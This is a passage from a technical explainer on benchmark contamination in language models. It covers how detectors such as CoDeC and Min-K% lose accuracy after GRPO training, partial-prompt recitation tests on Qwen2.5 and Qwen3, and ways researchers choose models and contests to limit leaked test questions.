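One of their examples uses Pythia 1.4B, an older model whose training data did not include GSM8K. The text is a GSM8K question about the number of boys and girls in a class. Adding another GSM8K question, about ticket prices at a ball game, made most of the text's tokens more probable. For example, if the average log-probability rose from −2.0 to −1.8, Δ would be 0.2 and the typical token probability would rise from 13.5% to 16.5%. With two physics abstracts from Pythia's training data, nearly every token became less probable, so Δ was negative.

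Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence. On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly, but the seen datasets were mostly samples of large collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, which are probably easier to recognise than a few hundred leaked questions.

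Results for Qwen2.5 are less clear. The 1.5-billion-parameter version had a contamination score of 100% on GSM8K's training set, which Qwen's developers used, and 27% on its test set, which they tried to keep out. But the 72-billion-parameter version scored only 45% on the same training set, too low to count as evidence of contamination. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on memorisation. Post-training can also cause false positives. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because it is tuned for chat and reasoning and so tends to end any text and start a reply.

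Mid-range CoDeC scores can be interpreted only by comparing models. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) measured 45.9% on MATH for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for a small Llama 3.2 model and 70.8% for a small Falcon 3 model, against 14.9% for Pythia 1.4B. They conclude that much of their MATH test set is solvable by recall. That conclusion is too strong, because CoDeC doesn't check whether a model knows the answers. At least about half of their 9,951 problems must also come from MATH's training set, where exposure is legitimate.

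### What detectors lose after reinforcement learning

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen seen question than to a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half. If two seen questions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unseen ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the seen question scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

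Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten detectors on models they had contaminated themselves (*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, October 2025, later at ICLR 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions from six benchmarks, including AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MinervaMath, with solutions written by a stronger model. They mixed these questions with ordinary training problems and kept the other half for comparison. Then they trained the model further with GRPO.

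The four detectors based on probability that worked best at the start all lost accuracy (average AUROC in %):

| Detector | What it uses | Before GRPO | After GRPO on clean problems | After GRPO that included the leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Probability compared with a second model | 89.1 | 80.1 | 74.9 |
| Loss | Average over all tokens | 75.5 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| Min-K% | Least probable tokens | 75.0 | 61.3 | 58.5 |
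| Max-K% | Most probable tokens | 69.8 | 52.4 | 50.0 |

After a longer training run of 156 steps, still short by the standards of published reasoning models, the last three detectors performed close to chance. LiRA performed best, but Wang and colleagues gave it access to the distribution of the training data, which an outsider auditing a secretive developer would not have.

The models' scores remained inflated. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks (in %) for models with and without the leaked questions in their fine-tuning data:

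| Starting model | Stage | Clean | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After fine-tuning | 38.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After GRPO on clean problems | 40.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | After fine-tuning | 33.3 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | After GRPO on clean problems | 35.4 | 41.7 |

The contaminated Qwen model's lead shrank from about 9 points to 5, and the contaminated Llama model's from about 7 to 6. Wang and colleagues report 7.1 points of remaining inflation for Qwen, but the 5-point figure is fairer because theirs compares the contaminated model after GRPO with a clean model that had no GRPO.

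The detectors failed after GRPO because it made the model more confident in general, and its confidence on unseen questions caught up with its confidence on the leaked ones. Forgetting does not explain the failure, since further fine-tuning on clean data left the contamination detectable and scores kept rising. Wang and colleagues attribute GRPO's effect mainly to clipping, which limits each update and may also help random rewards raise Qwen2.5's scores. Without clipping, GRPO lowered the loss detector's AUROC by only 2.2 points, compared with 14.2 points with clipping. That comparison is suggestive, but they stopped some runs early when training collapsed, so the models may have had different amounts of training.

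Leaks can also happen during reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, point out that this stage rewards correct answers and doesn't train the model to reproduce a given text, so it leaves little for probability-based detectors to find. They instead ask the model for a solution and then for a different one. At each token they measure entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. If the pattern of entropy is nearly the same in both solutions, the model may be stuck on a reasoning path that training rewarded. Their method improved AUROC by up to 30% over existing methods, most of which performed close to chance.

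Leaks during GRPO may affect scores less, at least after short training. When Wang and colleagues leaked the questions only at this stage, Qwen averaged 39.7%, compared with 40.5% for the clean model. Llama averaged 2.2 points more than its clean counterpart.

### Contamination through worked solutions

Detection was even harder when the starting model could already reason at length. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four such models, including three R1-Distill models, only on half of each benchmark with worked solutions. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained the most, going from 48.4% to 60.1%.

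Across the four models, the average AUROC was 60.4% for LiRA, 58.3% for the loss detector and 53.1% for a version of the partial-prompt test. These are close to chance, although LiRA reached 65.6% on the largest model. Results for single contests are very noisy. With 15 seen and 15 unseen AIME problems, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 11 points, so even 70% could be due to chance.

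After fine-tuning, the models' confidence was higher by similar amounts on the leaked and held-out questions. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had learned ways of reasoning that carried over to similar questions. If so, some of the higher score reflects practice for this type of test rather than recall of particular answers. Similarly, Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of a benchmark can raise scores on the other half.

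A developer's worked solutions are normally secret, so Wang and colleagues ran the detectors on answers that the model wrote during the test. This makes contamination harder to detect, because a model can be confident in its own answer to a question it has never seen. For the Qwen-based models, the "unseen" AMC and AIME 2024 questions may also have been in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make the seen and unseen halves harder to tell apart. Such exposure can't explain the results on AIME 2025, where LiRA scored 50.2% on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

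### Can post-training bring leaked items back?

Kocyigit and Yildirim seem to have found the opposite in January 2026. The contaminated models lost their lead during pretraining but regained a small one after post-training on clean data. They describe the leaked information as submerged rather than erased.

The two results are compatible because they concern different measurements. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared test scores and ran no detectors, while Wang and colleagues' main finding is about detectors. A model can benefit more from leaked questions while the evidence of exposure weakens.

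The contaminated models' lead shrank in one study and grew in the other, probably because the leaks happened at different stages of training. Wang and colleagues leaked the questions just before reinforcement learning, when their effect was strongest. Kocyigit and Yildirim leaked them much earlier, and the models trained on another 23 billion tokens of clean text before post-training began. Both sets of contaminated models ended a few points ahead of the clean ones.

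Kocyigit and Yildirim also compared fine-tuning with GRPO. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models led only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also led, by a smaller margin, on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning turns some of the leaked material into more general skill. GSM-Plus is weak evidence for this because its questions are altered versions of GSM8K's, so training on GSM8K is also practice for it. HumanEval is a better control. All the models were small and the number of leaked copies was the same throughout, so we don't know how the effect changes for larger models or other kinds of leak.

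### Testing a model without its reasoning

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a newer test that looks for memorised answers by preventing the model from reasoning. The test starts the model's reply with "The final answer is", so that the model has to answer immediately. It is repeated on a reference set of questions that use the same method with a different story and numbers. In one GSM8K question, a 12-inch stack of 6 books has 80 pages per inch, which makes 160 pages per book. The reference version has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks with 90 pages per inch, so the answer is 270. If a model correctly answers many more of the original questions than the reference questions, it has probably memorised some of the answers.

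The researchers convert the gap between the two sets into a "contamination confidence" that ranges from 0.5, for no evidence, to 1. The name is a little misleading, because the number is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming even odds before seeing the evidence. A result that just reaches the usual 5% significance level gets 0.71.

Lan and colleagues first tried the test on training sets that the models were known to have used. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct correctly answered 49.3% of the original MATH training problems, 43.1% of the paraphrased ones and 31.3% of the reference problems. On GSM1k, which was released after the model, the difference was only about 1 point. When the model could reason normally, the gap disappeared, and it scored 95.8% on GSM8K's original training questions and 96.2% on the reference set. Lan and colleagues conclude that reasoning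 masks memorised answers, because a capable model can solve both versions.

Olmo is a useful check, since its developers document that they used MATH's training set. Lan and colleagues tested 700 of its problems on two fully post-trained models:

| Model | Measure | Original problems | Reference problems | Contamination confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B Instruct | Correct answers (%) | 14.3 | 10.0 | 0.879 |
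| Olmo 2 7B Instruct | Probability of the correct answer, per token | 0.113 | 0.082 | above 0.998 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Correct answers (%) | 22.1 | 17.0 | 0.992 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Probability of the correct answer, per token | 0.171 | 0.126 | above 0.998 |

The test therefore detected exposure that had survived all of post-training. The effect is small, at about 30 problems out of 700 for Olmo 2 and 36 for Olmo 3. Lan and colleagues report no result for Olmo on problems it had not seen, so part of the gap could have another cause. Contest problems often have neat answers such as 1 or 2, which a model forced to guess may get right more often than the answers to the altered versions. Human raters considered 94 of 100 MATH pairs equally difficult, but problems that are equally hard to work through may not be equally easy to guess.

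In a more direct reply to Wang and colleagues, the researchers contaminated a Qwen2.5-Math model with paraphrases of half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, through fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Without reasoning, the model answered 26.7% of the originals and 16.7% of the reference versions on a sample of 1,000 leaked questions. On the half it had not seen, contamination confidence stayed between 0.55 and 0.64. So reinforcement learning does not remove every trace of contamination. But the model was heavily exposed, with six paraphrases of each question in training, and nobody has run this test on the models from Wang and colleagues' experiments.

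The test gives a mixed result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500. The model answered 34.0% of the originals and 32.4% of the reference problems, which is no evidence of contamination. But it gave the correct answers a clearly higher probability on the originals (0.330 against 0.256). This fits the small drop that Huang and colleagues found when they changed the numbers in MATH's test problems. The post-trained model seems to have some memory of the answers, but not enough to account for much of its score.

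### What a negative result is worth

The value of a negative result depends on how often the detector finds contamination when it is present. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being contaminated, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean models. A negative result lowers that chance to about 10% if the detector catches 90% of contaminated models, but only to about 46% if it catches 20%.

The detection rate for a post-trained model with secret training data is unknown, because it depends on how many times the model saw the questions, whether they came with worked solutions, and how much training followed. Researchers can roughly estimate this rate by running the detector on a dataset that the developer admits to using, such as GSM8K's training set for Qwen2.5. If the detector misses that dataset, as CoDeC did with the 72-billion-parameter model, a negative result on the test set is very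 weak evidence that the model never saw the test questions. If it detects the dataset, a negative result is stronger evidence, though the model may have seen the training set far more often than any leaked test questions.

The base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 reproduce more benchmark text than the post-trained versions, so outsiders have a better chance of detecting contamination when a developer also releases the base model. When only the post-trained model is available, a negative result is weak evidence that its benchmark scores are uncontaminated.

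## Why can a newer model version make an old benchmark less reliable?

More text about a benchmark's questions appears after it is published. Each new version of a model usually trains on more text than the last, including newer text, so it has more chances to learn the questions. An old benchmark can therefore be a less reliable test of a developer's newest model than of the model it replaces. Qwen models fit this pattern only partly. Qwen3's base models recite more of MATH-500 than general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of similar size, but they show no sign of having memorised AIME 2025, although that contest took place before their release.

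### How a benchmark ages

AIME 2025 falls between two versions of Qwen. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, students sat the two AIME papers in February 2025, and Qwen3 came out at the end of April 2025. Qwen2.5 can't have trained on those papers. Qwen3 could have, and so could later releases in the family, such as the Instruct models of July 2025. The test could lose its value in four steps:

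1. Contestants and teachers post the problems and solutions on forums soon after the exam.
2. Researchers adopt the problems as a test, store them in code repositories and print them in papers with models' answers. The appendix to the paper by Wu and colleagues, for instance, contains worked solutions to questions from MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024.
3. The developer collects text for the next version after these pages have gone online, so the new training cutoff is later than the contest.
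4. The developer adds more synthetic problems in the style of the contest. If an older version that can recite test questions writes them, it may copy some of those questions into the training data.

The third step depends on the training cutoff, which can be much earlier than the release date. *Test of Time* (2025) lists a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released a year later, and July 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. DeepSeek-R1-0528 came out in May 2025, three months after the AIME, but its cutoff was about seven months before the contest.

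Alibaba has not published a training data cutoff for Qwen3. The model was released only eleven weeks after the second AIME exam, and pretraining on up to 36 trillion tokens takes time, so Alibaba had probably collected most of the pretraining text before the contest. The problems could still have entered the data at a later stage of training.

Dates can show only that a model could have been exposed to a benchmark. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B did much better than other models on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. It suggests contamination, citing as evidence that MNLI dates from 2018 and the model from 2024. But nearly every large language model in use today is newer than MNLI, so the dates don't explain why one of them did better than the rest.

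### Qwen3 recites more of MATH-500

The problems in MATH-500 have been public since 2021, so both versions of Qwen could have trained on them. Two groups gave Qwen3 the partial-prompt test, in which a model completes a question from its opening part. Wu and colleagues published results for three sizes in July 2025, and Tu and colleagues covered six sizes in September 2025. The table shows the percentage of questions that each base model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the question. All columns except the first come from the September study.

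| Base model | MATH-500, July study | MATH-500, September study | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 41.2 | 30.0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 27.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | – | 41.2 | 40.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | – | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | – | 10.2 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8 | 18.8 | 30.0 | 0 | 1.9 |
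| Qwen3-8B | 32.0 | 29.6 | 33.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6 | 39.8 | 40.0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 45.6 | 40.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

At similar sizes, the newer general-purpose models recited more of MATH-500. The share recited rose by 11 or 12 points from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, depending on the study, and by 13 points between the two 14-billion-parameter models. Qwen3-4B recited about as much as Qwen2.5-7B, which has nearly twice as many parameters. The difference was only 4 points for the largest models, but their designs differ, since Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

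Better memory of MATH-500 explains the rise more convincingly than a better ability to guess how a question ends. If the newer models were just better at guessing, they should also have improved on SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Tu and colleagues used as a control, but Qwen3 did no better there than Qwen2.5 at any comparable size. In the July study, the Qwen3 base models also failed to complete any of the 100 LiveMathBench questions from a 60% prefix.

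A later cutoff can't fully explain that better memory, because the questions were already online when Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. The amount of training text may matter more. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on up to twice as many, so Qwen3's training text may have contained more copies of each question. Alibaba may also have included a larger share of mathematics in that text, or repeated the mathematics more often.

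A model's size and specialisation affect how much of a benchmark it can recite at least as much as its version does. Within Qwen3, the share of MATH-500 that a model could recite rose from 6.4% at the smallest size to 45.6% at the largest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised for maths and seven months older than Qwen3, recited 23 points more than Qwen3-8B in one of the two studies and 12 points more in the other.

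### Where a later release date misleads

A model released after a test has not necessarily memorised it. Qwen3 came out after AIME 2025, but when Wu and colleagues gave six Qwen3 models the first 60% of each problem, none completed a single one exactly. When given the first 80%, the base models each completed 3 of the 30 problems, the same number as Llama3.1-8B, which was released before the contest.

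The one exception in the table is the 6.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. That figure must be slightly wrong, since no whole number of problems out of 30 gives 6.0%, and it probably means two problems. Larger models generally memorise more, but the larger Qwen3 models completed none, so those two completions were more likely luck than memory.

A score of zero on this test rules out the kind of recall that Qwen3 shows on AIME 2024, where the 14-billion-parameter model completed 10 or 12 of the 30 problems from the same prefix. The problems could still have been in the training data.

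MinervaMath is another counterexample. It has been online since 2022, but the three Qwen3 base models in the July study completed only two, none and one of its 272 questions, despite having later cutoffs and twice as much training text.

Which version looks cleaner can depend on whether base or post-trained models are compared. The post-trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 5.2%, 5.8% and 7.4% of MATH-500, against 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% for their base models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 10.4%, so a comparison of only the post-trained models would suggest that Qwen3 was cleaner. Anand's audit gives the same impression, with a signal close to zero for Qwen3 after calibration.

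The base and post-trained versions of the 14-billion-parameter model both answered 74.0% of MATH-500 questions correctly when given the full text. When given only the first 60% of each question, the base model still answered 49.6% correctly, but the post-trained model answered 24.8%. The post-trained model may be working out more of the answers, or it may still use memorised solutions that it no longer recites.

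Yan and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's internal calculations and found mixed signs of memorisation. Training with incorrect rewards raised its scores substantially, as it did for the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama's and Olmo's scores stayed low. Two of the internal measurements also resembled those of the older Qwen model. But the training improved Qwen3-8B's ability to complete questions less than it improved the older model's, and copying activations between the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-8B did not produce the older model's distinctive pattern in the middle layers. On that measure, Qwen3-8B looked more like Llama and Olmo. The researchers conclude that Qwen3-8B has less leakage, or that faulty rewards activate it less.

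This comparison may reflect post-training more than the model version. By Qwen's naming, Qwen3-8B is a post-trained model, which recites far less than its base version, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model. Testing Qwen3-8B-Base would show more fairly whether the newer version depends less on leaked answers.

### Scores before and after a training cutoff

People used cutoffs to detect contamination before Qwen2.5. In March 2023, the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and none of 10 recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a much larger scale, using Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both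 had a cutoff of September 2021.

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading if problems had become harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub. A problem's popularity there should help a model only if the model trained on those pages. They fitted a regression of the form

performance ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff

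which lets difficulty and popularity have different effects before and after the cutoff.

The results are in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5%, which would take a pass rate of 50% to 51.1%. For problems from after the cutoff, the increase was 0.0%. On older Project Euler problems, the same increase in mentions raised the odds by 47.8%, enough to take a pass rate of 50% to about 60%. Neither model solved any of the 73 Project Euler problems from after the cutoff, so the researchers could not estimate the effect of GitHub mentions there.

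The fact that the popularity effect disappears on Codeforces is better evidence of contamination than a fall in scores alone, because a general rise in difficulty would not obviously remove the effect. But the evidence is weaker than the published significance levels suggest, because the analysis treats every test case as a separate trial, and some problems have more than 500. A program that passes one of a problem's test cases will often pass the others, so the results are less independent than the regression assumes. The newest problems had also had less time to spread on GitHub, which makes a popularity effect harder to detect.

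Roberts and colleagues predicted that newer models with later cutoffs would keep making existing benchmarks stale. They also noted that a cutoff is not a strict boundary, since OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of later data.

### Practice for the test

A newer version can also score higher on an old benchmark because its training data contains more examples of the same task. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, studied this in 12 models, including several from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and open-weight models such as the first LLaMA. They count training examples of a task as contamination even when the test items did not leak.

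One study compared the release dates of 16 classification datasets with the dates when developers collected each model's training data. Of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was older than the training data in 136 and newer in 56. Models beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label, significantly more often when the dataset was older than their training data.

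Newer datasets might be harder, so Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models. They also checked how well smaller models did after fine-tuning on each task, and found no relationship between those scores and a dataset's release year. That makes rising difficulty a less likely explanation, although a task can be easy to learn through fine-tuning and still be hard for a model given no examples.

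Li and Flanigan compared OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which had training data up to October 2019, with text-davinci-002, which had data up to June 2021. The newer version did better on datasets from before 2021 but worse on those from 2021 onwards. A general improvement in ability should have raised scores on both. Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI's tuning favoured the older tasks. That tuning could have included the test items, practice on similar ones, or both.

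Evidence from training data is less clear. A search of the fine-tuning data of Vicuna, a model based on LLaMA, found 33 examples of RTE, a test of the same kind as MNLI. Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on RTE, but it also scored 10.3% higher on StrategyQA, for which the search found no examples. Alpaca, another model based on LLaMA, scored 24.2% higher on a dataset with no examples in its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can evidently raise a score in ways other than exposing the model to examples of the test.

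Li and Flanigan say that comparisons based on dates are likely to catch contamination when it exists, but acknowledge that they are also likely to raise false alarms. A dataset's release date can also hide contamination. Later GPT-3 versions did unusually well on FOMC, a financial dataset released after their training cutoffs. Its creators had already tested it on GPT-3 models, and OpenAI may have used their inputs for training.

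In *Training on the Test Task* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt measured more directly how practice on a task affects benchmark scores. They fine-tuned older and newer models on the same task data before comparing them on MMLU and GSM8K. This removed most of the newer models' lead.

Suppose an older model scores 40% and a newer one 55%. Fine-tuning both on the same examples raises their scores to 60% and 62%. The newer model's lead has fallen from 15 points to 2, so most of its original lead probably came from preparation that the older model lacked. The result also suggests fine-tuning every model on the same examples before comparing them. This requires extra training but not access to the original training data.

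### Recent studies that find no drop

Newer studies comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff have not always found a drop. *Test of Time* used questions in the style of RealMath, which asks about results from research papers, and extended them to 26 months of mathematics and physics. It tested two models with different cutoffs from each of four families. For example, the listed cutoffs are October 2023 for DeepSeek-R1 and July 2024 for R1-0528. If exposure mattered, each model should have scored lower on questions from after its own cutoff, but the study found no such decline.

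This is good evidence that a later cutoff doesn't automatically raise scores on older material. It is weaker evidence about MATH-500 or the AIME, because contest problems appear in many places with their answers. A question drawn from a research paper may never have appeared online in the form the model sees, and few people copy or discuss a typical theorem. The experiments with deliberately contaminated models suggest that a few copies make little difference when a test requires a long written solution.

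*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) looked for the same decline in the English versions of Poland's final exams for doctors and dentists. In several cases, scores on the 2025 exams were close to the average for 2020 to 2024, and the 2026 scores did not stand out. If leaked questions had given the models a large advantage, scores on the newest exams should have been lower. However, most of the medical facts in a new exam are already in textbooks, so a model can recall what it needs without having seen the questions. An unusually easy recent exam could also hide a small decline.

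### Comparing gains on old and new tests

Researchers can separate general progress from an advantage on one test by comparing a new version's gains on an old benchmark and a fresh one. If the new version gains 20 points on the old test but only 8 on a fresh test of equal difficulty, general improvement can account for 8 of the 20 points, and the other 12 need another explanation.

In symbols, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two versions' accuracy on new problems, and let *I*₁ and *I*₂ be the inflation in their scores on the old test. Then

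gain on the old test = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + (*I*₂ − *I*₁)

gain on the fresh test = *p*₂ − *p*₁

Subtracting the gain on the fresh test from the gain on the old test leaves *I*₂ − *I*₁, the *increase* in inflation. If the old version scored 40% on the old test and 30% on the fresh one, its inflation was already 10 points. If the new version scores 60% and 38%, its inflation is 22 points. The gains are 20 and 8 points, and their difference of 12 correctly measures the change between versions but understates the new version's total inflation.

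The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The two tests are equally hard and require the same skills.
- Neither version has seen the fresh test or close variants of its problems.
- Both versions have the same prompt format, sampling settings and limit on answer length, or at least settings that suit them equally well.
- Scores have room to rise by the same amount on both tests.

Even if they all hold, the 12 points could come from practice on similar tasks and need not involve leaked questions.

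With 30 problems in each test, a 12-point difference would also be weak evidence. A single score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and this comparison uses four scores. If their errors were independent, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of about 18 points. Both versions answer the same problems, so some of the error cancels, but even if that halved the variance, the standard error would be about 13 points. For 12 points to equal two standard errors, each test would need roughly 140 to 280 problems, or five to nine years of AIME papers. Averaging many answers per problem reduces the error from sampling answers, but not the error from having so few problems.

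The AIME scores that Tu and colleagues measured allow a rough comparison of real versions. They used the same prompt family and marking program throughout and averaged 32 answers per problem (in %):

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 25.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 77.3 | 66.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.2 | 39.0 |
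| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 67.3 |

The older models came out before AIME 2025 and the newer ones after it, so only the newer ones could have been trained on its problems. AIME 2024 was available to all of them. If the 2025 problems leaked into the newer models' training data, the improvement from older to newer models should be larger on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024.

Qwen3-8B with thinking off scored 13.2 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025, so there is no sign of an extra advantage on the newer contest. DeepSeek's model derived from Qwen3 scored 22.5 points higher than its model derived from Qwen2.5 on AIME 2024 and 28.3 points higher on AIME 2025. The extra 5.8 points on AIME 2025 amount to fewer than two problems, and Tu and colleagues report that random seeds and sampling settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points.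 DeepSeek also used a newer model to teach the Qwen3-based one. Neither comparison gives good evidence for or against a leak.

In the same source, the score on MATH rose by only 1.3 points, from 83.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to 84.5% for Qwen3-8B with thinking off. The older model was a mathematics specialist that already solved most of the problems, which left little room for improvement. The gains on MATH and the AIME therefore aren't comparable, and the smaller gain on MATH doesn't mean that Qwen3's score is less inflated there.

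Newer versions are also more capable, and Qwen3's thinking mode, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, is a clear example. Turning it on raised Qwen3-8B's AIME 2025 score from 20.2% to 66.5% and its median output length from about 6,000 tokens to 18,000. Both scores come from the same trained parameters, and so the same exposure to the test, which means additional leaked questions can't explain the 46-point gain. Recalled answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the model did not reproduce the rest of any problem when given the first 60%.

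A higher score from a newer version therefore doesn't prove contamination. It doesn't prove better reasoning either, because Qwen3's base models have also memorised more of MATH-500 than their general-purpose predecessors had.

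## How do researchers choose models and benchmarks to limit contamination?

The simplest protection is to test a model on problems written after the model came out. Researchers can do this with an older model or a newer test. They can also use a model with public training data, repeat the study on several model families, or compare two training methods on the same model. These precautions guard against different risks, and most of them add expense, reduce statistical precision or make the results less relevant to current models.

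### Using a model older than the test

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, describe a training method in which one model plays two roles. It writes misleading hints for mathematics problems and learns to solve the problems despite them. They applied it to three Qwen models and favoured recent contests as tests, calling this a "structural safeguard against data contamination". Whether an AIME paper is clean depends on the model:

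| Model | Release | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | Possibly exposed | Clean | Clean |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | July 2025 | Possibly exposed | Possibly exposed | Clean |

AIME takes place each February. Zhang and colleagues date the Qwen3 models to August 2025, while *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) dates them to July, but the table is the same either way. Only AIME 2026 is clean for all three models.

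Zhang and colleagues argue that any leak of AIME 2024 did little harm, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 10.2% on it before their training. That argument doesn't extend to Qwen3, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 started at 61.5%, and Wu and colleagues found that the original Qwen3-4B base model could complete 5 of the 30 problems exactly when given the first 40% of each.

A model's release date is a safer guide than its stated training cutoff for choosing a benchmark it hasn't seen. A downloaded model's parameters don't change, so they can't contain anything written after the release. A stated cutoff may describe only the pretraining text, and later stages of training can use newer material. Some developers don't state a cutoff. Relying on release dates can rule out usable benchmarks, but this usually does less damage than trusting a leaked one. For example, it rules out AIME 2025 for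 Qwen3, although most of Qwen3's pretraining text probably predates that contest.

The rule must also cover any data the researcher adds. Zhang and colleagues took their training problems from two collections published in 2025, so those collections can't contain AIME 2026 problems.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) instead relies on its model's stated cutoff of July 2024. The model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. Most of the drop occurred because the model finished its reasoning less often. It solved all 11 of the 2025 problems on which it finished and none of the 19 on which it didn't, compared with 6.6% of the older problems on which it didn't finish. The paper interprets this last difference as a sign that the model had memorised some of the older answers, but the evidence is weak, because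 a model with a 6.6% success rate would get none of 19 problems right about 27% of the time.

An older model may not represent current ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 5.3% on AIME 2026, while the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 56.8%. A method that helps a model solve a third or fourth problem may not help one that already solves 17. Newer versions aren't always better, though. With thinking off, the largest of the first Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the agent tasks in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, but the July 2025 update of that Qwen3 model scored highest.

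### Testing on new contests

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on mathematics contests within hours or days of each contest. In 2025 they ran more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, for about $2,000 in usage fees. Their public leaderboard flags any model released after the contest.

They also used the contests to look for contamination in AIME 2024. Because the 2024 and 2025 exams may differ in difficulty, they compared models with human contestants. A model whose 2025 score would have placed it in the top 10% of people that year should place at about the same level in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this predicts, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest run by Harvard and MIT students.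 The method assumes that whatever makes an exam harder for people also makes it harder for models. The HMMT result makes contamination the more likely explanation, because a general mismatch between people and models should have affected both contests.

A new contest can include problems that were already online in some form. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 in HMMT 2025. For example, the first AIME 2025 problem asks for the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. This requires finding when *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, which somebody had already asked on Quora.

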